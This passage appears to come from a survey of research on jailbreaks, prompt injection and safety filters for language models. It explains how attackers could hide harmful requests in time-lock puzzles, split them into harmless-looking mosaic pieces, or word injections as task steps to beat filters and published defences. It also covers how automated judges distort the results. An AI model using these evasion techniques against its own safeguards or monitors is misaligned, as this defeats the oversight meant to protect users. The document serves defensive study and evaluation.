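| Prompt length in the theorem if β = 5 | 1.7 sentences | 2.6 sentences |
| Average attempts needed if each succeeds with probability α | 100 | 10,000 |

Cutting α a hundredfold doubles log(1/α) but lengthens the whole prompt by only 56%, because the other two terms stay the same. In general, dividing α by k adds log(k)/β sentences, whatever the starting value of α. The last row describes an attacker who cannot write such a prompt and only repeats a request. For that attacker, cutting α a hundredfold multiplies the work by a hundred.

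α is not quite the average-case risk defined earlier. It is a weight before any prompt arrives, whereas a user's request is already a prompt and may itself be evidence for the ill-behaved part.

### Do real models meet the conditions?

Any distribution can be split into two parts, so the theorem depends on its conditions about how the parts behave. The paper's abstract extends the result to any behaviour with a finite probability, which is more than the theorem proves. For example, a model could produce a harmful sentence one time in a thousand, at random, regardless of what came before. No prompt could make harmful output more likely, even though its probability is positive. This model does not meet the theorem's conditions because it has no part that keeps behaving badly.

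Real models respond to context, but β may shrink as the prompt grows. Wolf and colleagues show that a version of the result still holds if β shrinks as a power of the prompt's length, though the attacker may then need a much longer prompt. The power laws that Anil and colleagues measured for many-example prompts also imply slower growth than a constant β would.

Nobody can extract the ill-behaved part of a real model, so Wolf and colleagues built a substitute by fine-tuning a copy of Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on statements showing a bad trait, such as disagreeableness. They then prompted the original model with text sampled from this copy. The original took on the trait within a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicted. Across their experiments, they estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With those values, a hundredfold cut in α adds less than one sentence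 to the prompt length in the theorem.

These traits are much milder than the harms developers worry about most. The theorem also concerns only the score of the next sentence. Making a model talk like a malicious person does not give it knowledge it lacks, and a long set of dangerous instructions has to be correct throughout.

The experiments also suggested that RLHF might make the ill-behaved part easier to single out, though Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture. The estimated β was about five times higher for the chat model than for the base model. If α fell a hundredfold and β rose fivefold, a move from the upper left of the table to the lower right, the prompt length that the formula gives as sufficient would fall from 8.3 sentences to 2.6. Shorter prompts may work in either case, so the lower figure does not prove that the model has become easier to attack.

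Three further theorems cover protective prompts, conversations and best-of-n sampling. If the developer puts protective text before the user's input, the attacker has to add text roughly in proportion to its length. The estimates imply about 1.5 to 3 extra sentences of attack for each protective sentence. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies count as evidence for P₊, and the attacker has to outweigh them. If the system draws n answers and keeps the best one, the prompt the attacker needs grows by log(n)/β, so choosing the best of a hundred answers lengthens it by the same amount as cutting α a hundredfold.

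Best-of-n sampling, which chooses the best of several answers, does much better by average-case standards. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the largest possible average gain in reward for a given distance from the original model. In tests on safety and summarization, best-of-n came close to this limit, while DPO and two reinforcement-learning algorithms fell well short. A method can therefore be nearly optimal on average and still add only a logarithmic term to the length of the prompt an attacker needs.

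### Filters with less computing power than the model

A developer who cannot remove a behaviour from a model can put a filter around the model. Filters are usually much smaller than the models they protect, since a large filter would be slow and expensive. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied how an attacker can exploit this difference in computing power.

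Their main tool is the time-lock puzzle, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996. It hides a message so that opening it takes a set number of computing steps. The maker multiplies two large primes, p and q, to get n, and picks a number r. The key to the message is:

r^(2^t) mod n

This is the remainder after starting with r, squaring t times in a row, and dividing by n. As far as anyone knows, a solver who does not have p and q must do the squarings one after another, and extra processors do not help. The maker can first reduce the exponent 2^t modulo (p − 1)(q − 1), which is faster. For example, with p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the solver squares ten times to reach 16. The maker finds that 2^10 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and computes 2^4 = 16.

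In the proof, the attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle that looks like random digits. A language model uses random digits to choose its words, so the attacker supplies the puzzle as those digits and generates an ordinary, harmless-looking prompt. The target model recovers the digits from the prompt, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter that lacks the time to solve the puzzle can do little better than guess whether the prompt is harmless.

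Ball and colleagues proved several versions of the result. In the table, a polynomial-time filter is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the cryptographic key's length. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse.

| Filter on | Filters that fail | Cryptographic assumption | Extra condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Those much faster than the model | Repeated squaring has no shortcut | None |
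| Prompts | All polynomial-time filters | One-way functions exist | Model and attacker share a secret key |
| Prompts | All polynomial-time filters | Public-key encryption exists | Attacker uses the model's public key |
| Answers | All efficient filters, even slower than the model | Repeated squaring has no shortcut | The harm is itself very hard to recognise |

"Much faster" here means that if the model can take about t steps per token, the theorem covers filters that take far fewer than t^ε steps, for some ε between 0 and 1. If ε were one half, a model capable of a million steps would defeat filters limited to well under a thousand. The theorem might not apply to a filter with a tenth of the model's computing power.

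The result for output filters relies on an unusual idea of harm, in which the harm is hidden in a puzzle that even a powerful filter cannot solve and the outside world reveals it later. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complicated business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain customers. They accept that output filtering is easy when the harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem does not rule out a filter that catches plainly written instructions for a weapon. Such a filter could also catch the answer to a request that got past the input filter because it was hidden in a puzzle.

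The largest limitation of the theorems is that they prove only that some models defeat such filters, not that every model does. For any model, Ball and colleagues construct a modified one that behaves the same on almost all innocent prompts but checks each prompt for a hidden puzzle. No developer is known to have built such a model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes beyond the theorems by presenting the results as holding for any filter-based system.

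In the version published a year later, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) call the modified model's behaviour "stylized". They argue that an outside body imposing a filter without access to a model's internals would need one that works for every model, so a single counterexample matters. This is a reasonable argument about guarantees, but it does not estimate how often a particular filter will fail. The theorems also do not rule out filters that read the model's internal activity, and Ball and colleagues want auditors to have access to the weights.

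Real models can follow decoding instructions written openly in a prompt, which gives attackers a cruder version of the same method. Ball and colleagues tested 1,097 known jailbreak prompts on two small filters. Without encoding, 34% passed Meta's Llama Guard 2 and 79% passed Google's ShieldGemma. With simple encodings, 66% to 88% passed Llama Guard and 78% to 92% passed ShieldGemma, depending on the encoding. The theorem does not protect these prompts from detection, because the filter can read the decoding instructions. A developer could block all such prompts, but would then also refuse people who have innocent reasons to decode something.

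Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) combine the two lines of argument in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. They consider training that makes harmful answers less likely but leaves all of them possible. The ideal RLHF solution has this property because it multiplies each answer's probability by a positive number. They then add a filter that may query the model at most q times per prompt, and conclude that some harm must remain for any fixed q.

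That conclusion holds only if the filter must return one of the model's answers. A filter that can refuse could eliminate harm. Even a filter that must choose can do very well if it identifies harmful answers perfectly, because it fails only when all q answers are harmful. If each answer to a prompt were independently harmful with probability 24%, sixteen answers would all be harmful less than once in a billion times.

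The filters that Dutt and colleagues tested did far worse. For the largest model in their main results, the harmful rate on adversarial prompts fell from 24% with one query to 12% with sixteen and 9% with sixty-four. They interpret this as a floor above zero, but the rate was still falling at the highest number of queries for every model and filter in those results. They labelled answers with keyword rules, and a rule that wrongly flags some harmless answers would by itself produce a floor in the measured rate. The experiment is better evidence that simple filters recognise harm poorly than that a permanent floor exists.

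### Harmful answers from harmless parts

All of these results assume that each prompt or answer is either harmful or harmless. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, questioned whether a filter can make that judgement from a single answer. If a user can ask the model to rewrite its output in any reversible code, and the filter cannot determine which code the user chose, then any permitted text could be an encoded version of a forbidden one. A filter that has to be certain must therefore block everything or nothing.

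This shows that certainty is impossible, but a filter can still be useful by estimating what is likely. Text that reads as a cake recipe is almost always a cake recipe rather than a coded message. The user also has to tell the model which code to use, and an input filter may detect that instruction. Glukhov and colleagues make a separate argument about inputs, based on Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can determine what a program will do from its text. They acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited.

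Glukhov and colleagues also describe a method that needs no secret code, which they call a mosaic prompt. A user can split a harmful project into harmless pieces, request each one in a separate conversation, and put the pieces together. For example, ransomware locks a victim's files and demands payment, but many of its functions also appear in legitimate programs. A filter that examines one conversation at a time therefore has no harmful request to block.

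The attacker in a mosaic attack must know how to combine the pieces, so the attack is less useful when more of the difficulty is in combining them. At the extreme, a model that supplies single letters gives no help, because anyone who can arrange them into the forbidden text already has it. A mosaic attack may save a skilled programmer a lot of time but give very little help to a beginner who does not know what to ask for.

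Mosaics also make attack success rates misleading when each answer is judged separately, because the rate would be zero even if the user ended up with a working harmful program. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) therefore argues that robustness gives "a false sense of safety", and that evaluators should measure how much a model's answers help someone infer dangerous information. It adds that proper defences against such inference will make models less useful to ordinary users.

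### The existence of an attack and the cost of finding it

A proof that a bad prompt exists does not show how hard it is to find. Wolf and colleagues partly address this with a further theorem, which assumes a limit on how much the evidence varies from one sampled text to another. Most sufficiently long texts drawn from the ill-behaved part will then work as attacks. Using their estimates for disagreeableness, nine in ten five-sentence samples would work. But an attacker needs a good substitute for the ill-behaved part. For disagreeableness, an attacker can easily make one by fine-tuning an open model on disagreeable statements. A substitute that produces accurate and dangerous technical advice may be much harder to make, and someone who had one would have less need to attack another model.

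Deployed systems also limit how long an attacker can search. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, leads to a ban with probability b, and otherwise has no effect. The chance of succeeding before a ban is:

p / (p + b)

If b is 10%, this chance is 9.1% when p is 1%, but only 0.1% when p is 0.01%. Bans therefore preserve nearly all of a hundredfold average-case improvement against an attacker who only repeats requests. They help less if the attacker can easily open new accounts, and not at all if the attacker has downloaded the model. An attacker can also develop a prompt on an unmonitored open model and send it to the protected model only when it is ready.

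Monitoring can help against mosaics too. In the worst case that Glukhov and colleagues describe, a user extracts a forbidden text one binary digit per conversation, so a text of 1,000 characters at eight digits each would take 8,000 conversations. Each answer is harmless, but a provider that looks at the whole account could easily notice the pattern. A mosaic of three or four ordinary programming requests would be much harder to spot. Glukhov and colleagues recommend access controls and user monitoring, as in other areas of computer security where perfect detection is impossible.

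An attack may also require only one person to search for a prompt that works. Once that person publishes it, others can use it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it. Quanta Magazine notes that developers can often block a prompt quickly by updating a filter, without retraining the model.

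## Prompt hardening and other published defences under adaptive attack

Researchers can only find out how hard a defence is to break by attacking it. Developers who publish a defence usually test it against a fixed list of older attacks and report that few or none succeed. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues released a harder test of twelve published defences, in which they adapted the attack to each one. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Nasr and colleagues presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

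### How prompt hardening works

Three of the twelve defences change only the prompt, so a developer can add them without retraining the model. Two of these address prompt injection. When a model summarises an email, it receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the email as one sequence of tokens. Nothing in that sequence reliably separates the instructions it should follow from the text it should only read.

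Spotlighting adds a signal of this kind. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, proposed three versions, all of which mark the untrusted text:

- Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the untrusted text, and the developer's instructions tell the model to obey nothing in between.
- Datamarking replaces every space in the untrusted text with an unusual symbol, so that "meet me at noon" becomes "meet^me^at^noon". The signal then runs through the whole text.
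- Encoding converts the untrusted text into a standard code such as base64, which a capable model can decode as it works.

Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tested these defences on 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, a plain warning in the prompt made almost no difference, while delimiters cut the attack success rate by about half. Datamarking cut it from about 50% to 3.1% when the task was to summarise a document, and encoding cut it to zero. Datamarking did not lower the model's scores on four ordinary language tests. Encoding lowered them badly for GPT-3.5-Turbo, though not for the stronger GPT-4.

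These were all prewritten variations on one simple attack. Hines and colleagues themselves advised against delimiters, because an attacker who learns what the developer's prompt looks like can insert delimiters too.

There is also some doubt about why spotlighting works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version for email that inserts a marker every eight characters. The markers helped mainly by breaking up the injected instruction's tokens, which made the model less likely to react to the instruction. A defence that depends on how text splits into tokens would probably work poorly in some languages.

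Prompt Sandwiching, the second defence against injection, repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. The third prompt defence, robust prompt optimisation (RPO), targets jailbreaks. The developer collects known attacks, generates more with automated tools, and uses the model's gradients, roughly as the gradient attack does, to search for protective text that stops them.

### The twelve defences

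Three more of the defences train the model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers targets jailbreaks, while StruQ and MetaSecAlign target prompt injection. Four others are filters. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, and Model Armor is a commercial product from Google.

The last two rely on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Data Sentinel instructs a separate model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the document under test. If the model does not repeat the key, the document probably contains an instruction that the model followed instead. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a request to summarise what the agent has read. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from the document rather than the user.

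Nasr and colleagues attacked these defences using automated search, machine learning and over 500 human testers. They tested eight of the twelve on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which an agent reads emails, calendars and messages that may contain injections. AgentDojo includes a static attack, so its results can be compared directly with those of the adaptive attacks. The table gives results for the filters, MELON and the first two prompt defences with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, and the third column repeats the adaptive attack on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. MetaSecAlign is itself a model, so it has no separate underlying model. Dashes mark AgentDojo measurements that do not apply.

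| Defence | Static attack | Adaptive attack | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| RPO (prompt) | – | 96–98% | – | – |
| Circuit Breakers (training) | – | 100% | – | – |
| StruQ (training) | – | 100% | – | – |
| MetaSecAlign (training) | 5% | 96% | – | 73% |
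| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON (secret check) | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
| Data Sentinel (secret check) | – | over 80% | – | – |

Nasr and colleagues highlight that the static attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two prompt defences, while the adaptive one succeeded over 95%. The 1% comes from combining Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign, which on its own already held the static attack to 5%. On Gemini, Spotlighting hardly reduced even the static attack. This may be because Nasr and colleagues describe the delimiter version, which Hines and colleagues advised against. The other versions, datamarking and encoding, might have done better, though neither was designed to resist an attacker who adapts.

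The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a developer who ran only that test could not have told a useful defence from a useless one.

### Why they failed

The prompt defences make the user's task more prominent, but an attacker can succeed by wording an injection as a step that the task requires, which this emphasis does nothing to rule out. Nasr and colleagues saw no difference between the kinds of attack that worked on models with these defences and on models without them.

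Filters had a related problem. Many successful injections looked like routine office notes, so a filter that blocked them would also block many genuine ones.

Training on known attacks failed because, as researchers had already found with image classifiers, a network trained to resist a fixed set of attacks often remains vulnerable to new ones. Nasr and colleagues argue that training helps only if the developer keeps searching for new attacks throughout (the inner maximum in Mądry and colleagues' formula), and then only against the kinds of attack in that search. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of R2D2, a model trained against a gradient attack. It resisted similar attacks fairly well, but an attack that rewrites the request in ordinary language still worked. Data Sentinel's detector was also trained with a min–max method,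 and the learning attack got past it in every case. Searching for attacks during training is evidently not enough if the search is weaker than the attacker's.

### Which defences held up better

PIGuard was the most resistant filter, though the search still succeeded against it in 49% to 71% of scenarios, depending on the underlying model. But with PIGuard on, Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. Some of PIGuard's resistance may come from blocking much of its input, malicious or not, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that the resistance would last if the filter were tuned to an acceptable false-alarm rate.

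The underlying model mattered about as much as the defence. GPT-5 Mini without any defence resisted the search better than Gemini did with any defence except PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues write that the prompt defences offer no robustness beyond that of the undefended model, but this does not fit their results for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting lowered the attack's success rate from 75% to 47%, or about 22 fewer successes across 80 scenarios. They warn that individual runs of the search vary a lot, so repeated runs would be needed to know how much of the improvement is real. They also expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini, but they did not test this.

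The human testers competed for $20,000 in prizes and, between them, beat every challenge, including the 29 scenarios that the search also attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of those. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Part of the humans' advantage therefore came from having hundreds of testers.

Most individual submissions failed, so defences can also be compared by the share of submissions that succeeded. Against one Gemini configuration, 11.1% succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. MELON lowered the rate for five of the six configurations tested. Spotlighting lowered it for only two of six, and for one Gemini model the rate rose from 28.8% to 43.7%. Spotlighting probably did not make that model easier to attack. Participants differed in skill and could send as many submissions as they liked, so these rates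 are at best a rough guide to the effort an attack takes.

### Objections to the test

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers far more resources than most real ones have, but the search did not need many queries. It could send up to 800 per scenario, and most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200. Successful attacks on Gemini took a median of 13 queries with no defence, 14 with either prompt defence, and 46 with PIGuard. On GPT-5 Mini the medians ranged from 38 to 110. These figures leave out the scenarios where the search failed, so they understate the effort needed to beat the stronger defences, but a few dozen queries would still not stop a determined attacker.

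Attackers with a smaller budget succeed less often, but they still do better in adaptive tests than in static ones. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, tested agents in 21 scenarios. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time on the first try and 8.3–19.0% after fifteen rounds in which the attacker could respond to earlier failures.

The attackers also had unusually good information. The learning attack received the methods section of each defence's paper, and the search had access to each filter's confidence score for detecting an attack, which real filters rarely reveal. Nasr and colleagues reply that security researchers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows how a system works. That assumption is sensible for a published defence, but the results for MELON suggest that secrecy can provide some temporary protection. With Llama 3.3 as the underlying model, the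 search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any information about MELON and in 95% when given its design. The human testers, who did not know which defences they faced, had much less success against MELON than the search that was given its design.

Another objection is that developers combine defences, whereas Nasr and colleagues chose and attacked each one separately. They say that their attacks also got past combinations of filters. On AgentDojo, they also ran MetaSecAlign with each of the other defences. The search succeeded in 96% of scenarios against MetaSecAlign alone, 82% when they added Model Armor, and 64% when they added PIGuard. Adding a second defence can therefore help, but none of these pairs came close to stopping the attack. The twelve defences they tested did not include the filters that Anthropic built for its own models. Those filters have had much more investment.

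The success rates also can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each original paper's test where they could. An attack on StruQ succeeds if the model prints a set phrase, while an attack on Circuit Breakers succeeds if the model produces harmful content. For Data Sentinel, the figure is the model's accuracy at the attacker's task. Only the AgentDojo results are comparable with one another, though Protect AI's figures leave out some scenarios.

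Nasr and colleagues excluded systems in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted material, because injections are bound to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. The failure of the twelve defences they tested therefore does not extend to all designs. However, systems that plan first suit fewer tasks, since an agent often needs to read something before it can decide what to do.

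### Good scores that do not carry over

A filter may do badly on new attacks even if they were not adapted to that particular filter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten filters on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Most of the new prompts put a harmful request in a professional setting, such as research or business. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B did best overall, classifying 85.3% of all prompts correctly, but it scored 91.0% on the public prompts and only 33.8% on the new ones.

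This comparison needs care because about 500 of the public prompts were harmless conversations, while all but ten of the new ones were meant to be harmful. A filter that lets nearly everything through would therefore score much better on the public set even if it handled new attacks just as well as old ones. Young's totals make it possible to separate the harmful prompts. The last two columns are ranges because they depend on how each filter handled the ten harmless new prompts.

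| Filter | Correct, public | Correct, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–84% | 37–45% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The two strongest filters caught most of the harmful public prompts but only about a third or two fifths of the new ones, so their drop is real. LlamaGuard caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its apparent drop of 26 points doesn't reflect worse detection. Young recommends considering filters with small drops, such as Granite-Guardian-3.2, where new attacks are likely. Granite-Guardian-3.2 caught more of the new prompts than Qwen3Guard, but it also misclassified about a third of the harmless ones.

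Young suggests that the strongest filters may have been trained on the public prompts or fitted too closely to their style, but the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. The new set is also small, with a margin of error of about 8 points, and Young wrote it using attack styles that seemed likely to work. Some of its prompts hardly look harmful. One is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which a filter is arguably right to let through. Qwen3Guard's true drop is probably smaller than 57 points, though many prompts would have to be mislabelled to explain all of it.

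Two of the filters, language models that should reply with a verdict, instead answered the prompt in 11% and 14% of cases, sometimes with harmful content.

Complete chat models also perform unevenly. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests on 121 models with the providers' own filters switched on. Within each test, the average gap between a model's best and worst categories was 16.8 points for ordinary safety categories, such as kinds of harm, and 47.0 points for styles of jailbreak.

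Deniz and colleagues conclude that how well a model resists one style of jailbreak is almost no help in predicting how well it resists another. The 47-point difference does not quite establish this, because it would be just as large if one style were harder than the rest for every model. In that case, a model's score on one style could still predict its score on the others. The difference does show that a developer who tests only one or two styles can get a very misleading average.

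Their scores also show that an ordinary safety test reveals little about resistance to jailbreaks. All scores below run from 0 to 100, and a higher score in the last column means fewer refusals of harmless requests.

| Model | Ordinary safety | Jailbreak resistance | Answering harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.5 | 51.4 | 94.4 |
| Grok 3 | 94.0 | 47.4 | 94.4 |
| Claude 4.5 | 97.0 | 98.5 | 82.3 |
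| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.6 | 99.5 | 79.6 |

GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 scored almost the same on ordinary safety but 47 points apart on jailbreaks. The two models that resisted jailbreaks also refused more harmless requests, and across all the models, jailbreak resistance was moderately negatively correlated with answering harmless requests (r = −0.39). The jailbreak tests come from work published in 2023 and 2024, so newer models may have been trained on similar attacks. A score of 99.5 on these tests therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will resist an attacker who adapts.

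### How automated judges distort the results

Most of these studies involve too many answers for people to read, so researchers use a language model to judge whether each answer is harmful. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on 5.3 million answers. The attack success rates measured with the two judges differed by up to 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models. Differences this large can change which of two defences appears stronger.

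As in the attacks on Tülu 3, the judge's false alarms add up over many attempts and make a model look less robust than it is. With 800 independent attempts per goal, a judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in a thousand would report success on 55% of goals against a model that never gives a harmful answer.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* measured this by having human raters read only answers that one judge had already flagged as harmful. The raters found 1,437 of them harmful and 5,205 harmless. (The paper swaps the two percentages, but its description of the ratings fits these counts.) If only 22% of flagged answers are harmful, a single flag is weak evidence that an attack worked. Five flags on the same goal would be much better evidence, because if the errors were independent, the chance that at least one of the five answers was harmful would be 1 − 0.78^5, or about 71%. The paper therefore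 recommends collecting several flagged answers for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

Correcting for false alarms can change which attack looks strongest. In one comparison, best-of-N jailbreaking, with up to 10,000 attempts per request, had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. The human raters also found that answers did not become more harmful as the automated attacks went on.

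This study's design makes judges look worse than they are in general. Most failed attacks end in a plain refusal, which is easy to judge, but the human raters saw hardly any of those. The finding that judges do little better than chance therefore applies to the more difficult answers. The study also could not count harmful answers that the first judge missed, so it measures only that judge's false positives.

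Errors in the other direction make a model look more robust than it is. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attack that confuses the model may also confuse the judge, which then passes a harmful answer as safe. The paper describes an extreme case in which a developer uses the same judge as a filter inside the defence. The filter removes every answer that the judge would flag, so the defence gets a perfect score however many harmful answers the judge misses.

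The way researchers collect answers can also hide failures. Many tests, including nearly all of aiXamine's, make the model choose its most probable word at every step, so it gives the same answer every time. Beyer and colleagues note that a model can look safe under this setting and still give harmful answers a significant fraction of the time in normal use, where its words are partly random. Small mistakes in setting up an attack can also make a model look considerably stronger than it is. In one of Beyer and colleagues' experiments, mishandling a single invisible space character cut the success rate of a gradient attack by 28%.

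Using more judges does not reliably solve the problem. Deniz and colleagues rescored all their tests with a second judge, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.985. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found several kinds of request on which judges agreed almost unanimously and were mostly wrong. Beyer and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new attack or defence check around a hundred answers by hand.

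Nasr and colleagues checked all of their successful attacks by hand. This mattered because their learning attack had scored well against StruQ by repeating a string many times, without really defeating the defence. On AgentDojo, a program also checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's task, such as sending a particular email, so the result depends much less on a judge's opinion. Attacks wrongly counted as successful are therefore unlikely to explain the high success rates against the twelve defences.

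## Written principles in training and in filters: Anthropic's two systems

Hundreds of outside testers have spent thousands of hours trying to get past Anthropic's filters, Constitutional Classifiers, which Nasr and colleagues did not attack. The filters grew out of an older method, Constitutional AI, which uses a list of written principles to train the chat model itself.

### Training the model on principles

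RLHF for safety requires people to read and compare large numbers of harmful answers. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a language model do this work using a list of 16 principles. One principle favours the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

They started from a chat model that people had trained only to be helpful, so it usually went along with harmful requests. The first stage used that model's own corrections as training data:

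1. The helpful model answers a prompt meant to draw out something harmful.
2. The model criticises its answer in the light of a principle chosen at random.
3. It rewrites the answer to deal with the criticism.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with new principles until there are four revisions.
5. A pretrained model learns, by supervised fine-tuning, to give the revised answers directly.

Bai and colleagues had a model criticize and revise its own answers to 182,831 prompts, using written principles. A language model had written about three quarters of the prompts. The first revision usually removed most of the harm. The criticisms were often inaccurate, and large models did about as well without them. Adding more principles made the revised answers more varied but did not improve their harmlessness scores.

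The second stage is RLHF, except that a model replaces people in comparing answers to harmful prompts. The fine-tuned model generates two answers, A and B, to each of these prompts. A feedback model receives both answers along with a principle, and the probabilities it assigns to "A" and "B" become the label for training the reward model. People still supply the comparisons for helpfulness.

The strength of these labels affects how hard the training pushes. If the label says that one answer is better with probability q, a reward model that fits the label exactly gives that answer a lead of:

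log( q / (1 − q) )

A label of 99% means a reward lead of 4.6, while a label of 60% means a lead of 0.41. When the feedback model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, its labels were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, and the chat model learned to give extreme responses. Bai and colleagues got better behaviour by limiting those labels to between 40% and 60%. In the ideal RLHF solution, the odds of refusal grow exponentially with the reward lead, so capping the lead also limits how strongly the model learns to refuse.

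Crowdworkers tested the models by trying to bait them in conversation into saying something harmful. At each turn, they chose between answers from two models. Bai and colleagues turned 8,135 of these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The constitution-trained models were significantly more harmless than the RLHF models, and they were also less harmful at a given level of helpfulness.

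An Elo rating only ranks models against one another, so it does not measure how often any of them gave a harmful answer. Bai and colleagues also told the workers to prefer answers that explained their objections over equally harmless but evasive ones. The RLHF model had learned to give stock refusals, so part of the measured gain may come from better-explained refusals rather than fewer harmful answers.

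The crowdworkers' prompts were harder than ordinary traffic but easier than a determined attack. The workers could react to what the model wrote, but their conversations resembled those that had supplied the training prompts. Bai and colleagues listed robustness as a remaining problem. They hoped that a model that explained its refusals, and so stayed useful, would let developers train on far more automatically generated attacks.

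Constitutional AI changes who compares the answers, but the optimisation afterwards is the same as in RLHF. There is no obvious reason it would escape the weaknesses that Wei and colleagues described, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Claude, which Anthropic trained partly with Constitutional AI, provides some indirect evidence. When Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet without filters on a large set of jailbreaks, 86% succeeded. Claude's training combined several methods, so this result can't be blamed on the written principles in particular, but it shows that a model trained partly on principles can still be easy to jailbreak.

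### Training filters on principles

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used written principles to train filters instead. Their constitution lists the kinds of content that users are allowed to have and the kinds they are not. It would allow a recipe for mustard, for example, but not one for mustard gas. The first filters covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

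A version of Claude without safety training writes requests for every category on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software then adds variants of these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The developers add harmless text from contractors to reduce false alarms. If a new threat appears, they can edit the list and generate new training data without waiting for people to label examples.

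The input filter is a language model that reads the user's prompt. It also learns to block attempts to set up a code that would make the answer unreadable to anyone who had not seen the prompt. The output filter reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it at any token. To train the output filter, Sharma and colleagues minimise:

λ · L + Σ BCE(y, p_t), summed over every token t

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, p_t is the filter's estimate, after t tokens, of the probability that y is 1, and BCE is a penalty for wrong estimates. L measures how well the filter still predicts ordinary text, and λ sets its weight. The filter therefore learns to predict from an unfinished answer whether the complete answer will be harmful.

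In use, a single high score is enough to stop the answer, and the filter can't take that decision back. Training gradually takes this into account by defining p_t as:

p_t = (1 − ω) · s_t + ω · max(s_1, …, s_t)

where s_t is the filter's raw score at token t. The weight ω starts at zero, so that every token contributes to the learning, and reaches one three quarters of the way through. Using the maximum from the start could make training unstable, because the filter would learn from only the highest-scoring token.

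At a fixed rate of false alarms, detection improved with larger filters, more training data and more kinds of disguise in that data. Putting more resources into a filter therefore makes it more robust, at least against attacks fixed in advance.

### What the filters added

Sharma and colleagues combined known jailbreak techniques to build a collection of attacks around ten questions about chemical weapons. Their main test used combinations that the filters had not seen in training, including some designed to get past filters. They kept only prompts that worked on a model without safety training. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post announcing their paper, reports success rates of 86% without filters and 4.4% with them.

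Both figures are for a model that already had safety training, so the difference between them is the effect of the filters. The paper also separates the effects of the layers on a sample of prompts from a bounty programme in which outside testers attacked an earlier prototype. The table's columns differ in both filters and subject matter, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Protection | Bounty prompts that succeeded | Synthetic attacks that succeeded |
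|---|---|---|
| None | about 16% | nearly all, by selection |
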